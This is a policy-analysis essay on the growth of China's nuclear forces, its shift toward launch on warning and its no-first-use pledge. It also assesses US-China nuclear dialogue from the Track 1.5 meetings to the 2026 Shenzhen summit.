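China's force has grown a great deal since 2011, when Kristensen estimated it at about 240 warheads. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, put the total at approximately 620 in July 2026. The Pentagon most recently put it in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

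The two estimates are less independent than they appear. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's number from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. Their 620 must therefore include many warheads made for missiles that China is still fielding. The growth in launchers is easier to confirm because satellites can photograph construction. Since 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three desert fields for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. It has also been building 30 silos elsewhere for liquid-fuel missiles.

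In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel counted roughly 40 Chinese missiles that could hit the continental United States. China now has 475 launchers for missiles with that range, although Kristensen and colleagues think only about 300 may have missiles assigned to them. Cunningham and Fravel predicted that China would keep its strategy and add to its forces to make retaliation more certain. They were right that the forces would grow, but they expected the expansion to be modest.

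China's arsenal is still fairly small compared with those of its rivals. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) gives totals of around 3,700 warheads for the United States and 4,300 for Russia, so China has about a sixth as many as the United States. China's government says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" its security requires, but it has never given a number for that minimum, so the phrase could apply to 1,000 warheads as it did to 240. China is no longer building the "very small" force described in the manual, which would lose most of its weapons to a first strike and have a few left to cause terror.

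Erickson (2025) now sees China pursuing forces that offer "more flexible options" at many stages of escalation, including low-yield weapons for regional use. This resembles the limited deterrence that Americans read into Chinese texts years earlier. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon judges only that China is "probably" seeking the low-yield weapons, with yields below 10 kilotons. If China does deploy them, it will be harder to argue that its forces are good only for punishment.

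### Minutes instead of days

The change in alert level is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues believe China still stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, as it did when the manual appeared. They also think Xi's purges of senior officers, including the commanders of the Rocket Force, make him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. China calls its peacetime readiness "moderate".

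The Pentagon, however, reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos with missiles. It thinks they are for "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launching after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. Americans call this launch on warning. Korda, explaining the Pentagon's account, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars would then confirm the attack, probably in time for leaders to order a launch.

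Korda's team could not confirm from commercial satellite images that the silos were loaded, though the Pentagon has other sources. A missile in a silo also may not have a warhead on it. But launch on warning would not work if the warheads had to arrive from a distant depot, so China would have to install some of them in advance, at least during a crisis. It would also have to reverse the priorities in the manual, which put choosing the right moment above speed. China seems to be acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but nobody outside its government can yet show that this has become routine in peacetime.

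Launch on warning also makes the pledge harder to interpret. If American missiles were already in the air, China could fire and say that the United States had used nuclear weapons first. The manual's condition, "only after the enemy has carried out a nuclear attack", would be less clearly met, because no warhead would yet have exploded. Cunningham and Fravel classed launch on warning as a first-use posture. Kristensen and colleagues think that China could keep its present strategy even with the new silos and sensors, and point out that the United States and Russia have had similar systems for decades. In the worst case, a false alarm would lead a Chinese leader to start a nuclear war in the belief that he was retaliating.

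### The pledge in 2026

China's statements have changed much less than its forces, and in public its diplomats and military still both affirm no first use. On 16 October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the policy "has not changed and will not change", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026). He called the pledge the most meaningful form of transparency, which is close to the traditional view that Li Bin described. Four months earlier a defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, had also restated the pledge in response to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on China's arsenal. He told critics to stop "unfounded speculations", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

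Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the government has departed from the policy, but they do not regard it as absolute. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, which agrees with what Cunningham and Fravel heard. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's survival. This is much like the fourth situation in the manual, but Kulacki thought China was planning to threaten a nuclear strike, while the Pentagon thinks it might carry one out.

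Of the three features Kulacki found, China has abandoned the very small force, appears to be moving away from low alert and still declares that it will only retaliate. These changes do not by themselves show that he misread the manual, because officers who trained in 2004 to operate a small force could not have known what a later leader would build, and under the manual such decisions were not theirs. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. In his account, China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and feared that American missile defences and precision weapons could leave it unable to retaliate.

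If Zhang's dates are right, Kulacki described a policy that China's leaders had not yet decided to change. A critic would need evidence from before 2011 to show that he was wrong about that year, such as plans for a much larger force or training for a first strike. The buildup does count against treating the manual as a forecast. Kulacki came close to doing that when he wrote that the Second Artillery expected China to keep a small arsenal off alert "for the foreseeable future", an expectation that held for less than a decade.

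## Has better mutual understanding helped the talks since 2011?

Kulacki ended his article with advice for both governments. He wrote that the Americans should stop trying to choose China's delegates and use the talks to find out why China values a no-first-use promise so highly. They could doubt the Chinese policy as long as they took it seriously. The Chinese should try to understand why Americans trust such promises so little, instead of assuming that Washington wanted to dominate them. He thought it would help if they acknowledged how hard Americans found it to forget the Soviet pledge, especially when facing a country whose deterrent depends on secrecy and deception.

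American and Chinese experts did much of this in semi-official meetings that lasted until 2019. They spent years asking each other such questions, and both sides learned more. But the regular official talks that Washington wanted never began, and neither government did much with that knowledge.

### Practice or pressure

Li offered a different remedy in the same month as Kulacki's article. China's weapons scientists talked readily to foreigners while its missile officers did not, and Li traced the difference to how the scientists had started. In the late 1980s, he writes, they kept to technical subjects they could discuss with graphs and formulas, such as the consequences of nuclear war and ways of verifying cuts. They made friends, gained confidence and moved on to policy. Young Chinese scientists then trained at Princeton, Stanford, the Sandia weapons laboratory and Kulacki's own organisation,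 among other places. By 2011 most of these trainees had important roles in China's nuclear dialogues.

Missile officers had no such history, so Li proposed ways to build one. American universities could invite young officers as visiting scholars, the Pentagon and the Chinese military could write a glossary together, and Washington could publicly support the Track 1.5 meetings. He thought pressure might make matters worse.

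Li ruled out secrecy and foreign pressure, and called expertise "the only reasonable explanation" for the difference. That claim is too strong, because a physicist can discuss how to verify a treaty without revealing how China would fight, whereas a missile officer's expertise is in how China would fight. Li had also run the arms control division of one of the institutes he was praising, so he knew its methods firsthand and had reason to think well of them.

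The Track 1.5 series was a rough test of Li's idea that practice would make Second Artillery officers better participants, and he was right. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in *Taking Stock*, a review of the series edited by Roberts (2020), that the officers joined the Beijing meetings in 2009, first as observers in the back row and later as presenters. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, confirm the change and say that some of the officers' contributions gave valuable insights into their strategy and operations.

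Practice in talking did not lead to official talks, however. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants openly favoured them, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Roberts writes that the Communist Party had rejected the apparently unanimous advice of its experts to accept an American invitation. By then a shortage of expertise could no longer explain the refusal, which came from leaders who had not taken part in the dialogue.

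### An invitation without a definition

Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to an official nuclear dialogue in 2006, and the two defence ministries held one seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. China postponed the next session that year after the United States decided to sell arms to Taiwan. The Obama administration then invited China to regular high-level talks on strategic stability, and by 2013 it had waited two years for an answer.

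That wait led Roberts to complain publicly in August 2013. Kulacki replied that the US offer had a hidden condition, because Washington would not accept mutual vulnerability as the basis for talks. He predicted that China would probably respond well if the United States dropped the condition.

The Track 1.5 meetings support Kulacki's view of how much the condition mattered. In almost every session, Chinese participants looked for some sign that the United States would not try to escape Chinese retaliation. Senior Americans admitted privately that mutual vulnerability was already an "objective fact", but said that no president could announce it to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan. Washington never made the statement, so his prediction has not been tested.

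The Chinese gave so many other reasons for declining official talks that one American concession might not have been enough. Santoro and Gromoll report that Beijing expected the Americans to demand more transparency, did not want nuclear weapons at the centre of the relationship and thought the two arsenals too unequal. Later the Chinese argued that the Track 1.5 meetings made official talks unnecessary. They promised to begin "when the conditions are ripe" but would not name the conditions. In 2011, when Americans attributed the same worry about transparency to the Second Artillery, Li rejected that explanation.

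Some of the trouble came from the wording. Roberts had presented the open-ended offer as an incentive, but some Chinese experts blamed China's refusal on the offer's vagueness. They told the Americans they had not fully understood what President Obama wanted to discuss. "Strategic stability" sounded to them like a statement about the global distribution of power, and they wondered if Washington meant to preserve the status quo and hold back China's rise. This is good evidence for Kulacki's view that misunderstanding did practical harm, although a government that wanted to talk could have asked what the phrase meant.

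### What 22 meetings achieved

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million over 15 years on the 22 meetings of the Track 1.5 series, or roughly $230,000 per meeting. Attendance at the Beijing meetings grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, including generals, ambassadors and weapons scientists.

Reaching a common understanding of basic concepts took four or five years. Santoro and Gromoll, who both attended many of the meetings, write that if an American said the United States wanted to "strengthen deterrence", the Chinese looked alarmed, because to them the word suggested blackmail and compellence. This account supports what Kulacki and Li had written about *weishe*, and shows that the problem arose in the meetings as well as in the translated textbooks. Yao thought that each side eventually learned enough of the other's terms and traditions to communicate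 in a "substantially new and better form".

The Americans also partly changed their minds about China's no-first-use pledge. By Yao's account, they stopped questioning whether it was authentic but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Roberts, whose 2001 paper Kulacki had cited as an example of American doubt, concluded from conversation and study of China's forces that China had "designed and built a nuclear force consistent with the no-first-use principle". That conclusion is a large part of what Kulacki had wanted Americans to accept. Roberts added that China was modernising the force in ways that made limited use increasingly possible.

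Most Chinese participants came to see that a country could refuse to make the pledge without planning to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans explained their refusal mainly by pointing to their allies. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and might build their own nuclear weapons if they thought Washington had weakened that promise. Kulacki's article attributed American distrust to the Soviet pledge and did not discuss the allies, so a Chinese negotiator who followed his advice exactly would have missed an important American objection.

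Years of explanation did not remove suspicion about China's motives. Santoro and Gromoll had heard the Chinese case for an American no-first-use pledge many times, but they still found China's interest in one "muddled" and suspected that it really wanted to weaken American alliances. They reasoned that if China trusted the pledge, it would not need to be able to retaliate, and if it did not, the pledge would be worthless. But China might reasonably want a pledge that made an attack less likely, for instance by changing how American forces trained, and still keep its missiles in case the pledge failed.

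In other cases the Americans understood a Chinese fear, but their government did not act on it. American officials had long told China that their missile defences could not stop, and were not meant to stop, the large attacks that Russia and China could launch. Chinese analysts replied that China planned only to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and that even modest defences might stop those. The American assurance did not address this fear. Roberts explains the problem clearly, then reports that the United States had not adapted its assurances. He also concedes that the policies of three administrations often seemed to rest on underdeveloped thinking about China.

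Better understanding could even make a danger worse. The Americans said they worried about China keeping nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, hoping this would persuade China to reduce the risk. The Chinese answered that American concern made them more confident in the arrangement. This made sense from their point of view, because an enemy who fears hitting nuclear weapons by mistake may hesitate to attack the conventional ones.

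A discussion of war over Taiwan also exposed a disagreement. Each side believed that the other would have to decide whether to escalate, and that its own threats would be more convincing because it had the greater stake in the island. This disagreement could matter a great deal in a crisis, but the experts had no authority to settle it.

The series began to fail in 2018, when China postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department. No Rocket Force officers attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii. Chinese participants were having more trouble getting American visas, and several complained of harassment at American airports. The Pentagon agency ended its support that year, partly because Washington had threatened to do so if China would not agree to official talks and now felt it had to follow through.

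Chinese participants thought this unrealistic demand had deprived both countries of a useful channel. They had a point, because closing the channel did not bring Beijing into official talks. McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that the Trump administration instead tried to bring China into arms control talks with Russia, but Beijing repeatedly refused because its arsenal was so much smaller.

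Participants' verdicts on the meetings depend on what they had hoped for. Yao called them "successful and fruitful", and Roberts also judged them a success. Santoro and Gromoll called them a "mixed success", since one of the main American aims had been to prepare the way for official talks. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, wrote that nearly two decades of dialogue had done too little to stop the two countries sliding into confrontation. Santoro and Roberts had also helped to organise meetings. All five were well placed to judge whether the experts understood each other, but they had less opportunity to see what Chinese leaders made of the results.

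### Official talks since 2023

American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), this was the last such meeting because China declined to follow it up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. China had given much the same reason for postponing the second Pentagon seminar 15 years earlier.

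China has been more willing to work on vocabulary with a larger group. The five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have met informally since 2010, and China led their work on a common nuclear glossary, which they published in 2015. Critics called the glossary a distraction from disarmament, and it did not reduce anyone's arsenal. But the work was not pointless, because the Track 1.5 experts had needed years to sort out a handful of terms. The criticism is fairer if governments offer a glossary as a substitute for negotiating.

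The five met again in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, and none has publicly said what they discussed. By then, American officials had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Washington was quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and an American accusation that China had set off a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. CNN reported that the two governments had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). CNN's source said China had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials denied this on 9 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

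Such visits would revive the kind of exchange that the two countries' weapons laboratories ran in the 1990s, until American allegations of Chinese spying ended it. The Chinese laboratories later said they would resume only if the US government formally acknowledged that the exchange had been beneficial. In the Track 1.5 meetings, Chinese participants cited the episode as proof that working-level cooperation could backfire when leaders did not trust each other. The Americans believed that such cooperation could build trust at higher levels.

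The public exchanges that autumn were less friendly. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation about testing at an event at the United Nations, and several diplomatic observers called his presentation "confrontational". Yeaw had co-written the 2009 article on Chinese missile forces that Kulacki criticised.

Six weeks later Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. But Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had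 asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped building. If his account is accurate, the two sides were bargaining over numbers, which they can do without agreeing on a theory of deterrence.

The three leaders also committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) uses the phrase for China's whole relationship with the United States, alongside peaceful coexistence and balanced development. That broad meaning is close to the one that confused the Americans in the early Track 1.5 meetings, although Chinese experts had later become more receptive to the narrower American one. Officials will have to find out whether the three leaders mean the same thing by the phrase.

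### Lessons for technical talks

A glossary that recorded both meanings of "strategic stability" would have helped the officials drafting the Obama administration's invitation see that Chinese readers might take it as an offer to discuss China's place in the world. The officials could then have added a sentence about crises and arms races. The 2008 glossary gave this sort of warning about "limited deterrence" by stating that scholars disagreed. Negotiators who insist on a single definition may spend years on it, or settle on one so general that it hides the difference in meaning.

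The people who use the terms in their work also need to help define them. Scientists wrote the 2008 glossary without the missile forces, who never fully accepted it, and Li's proposed military glossary was meant to fill that gap. But even after missile officers had joined the Track 1.5 meetings, the decisions were still made by party leaders in Beijing and politicians in Washington who had not heard the explanations. Experts therefore need a way to tell those leaders what they have learned, and some sign that the leaders want to hear it.

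The format of a meeting affects how much people will say. Chinese participants at first vetoed any discussion of nuclear crises. They later agreed to study a crisis, and both sides thought they could speak more freely if the exercise involved invented countries, or India and Pakistan. Small groups and role-playing also helped participants speak more freely. Li's scientists had similarly found it easier to talk when they began with formulas and left policy for later.

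The Track 1.5 record suggests a practical test for telling a dispute about words from a dispute about interests: whether each side can state the other's position in terms the other accepts. When the United States issued its invitation, the two governments could not have done this for "strategic stability", so more explanation was worthwhile. By 2020 Roberts could describe the Chinese objection to missile defence as Chinese analysts did, but the objection remained. Another definition would not have helped, because China wanted the United States to limit its defences and the United States did not want to.

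A dispute of that kind calls for an exchange of assurances, and Li proposed one in his chapter for Roberts's review. The United States would assure China that it did not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it would not seek an equal number of weapons. Both assurances have become harder to believe. By the time Li wrote, Congress had deleted the word "limited" from the law on American missile defence, and China has since built hundreds of missile silos.
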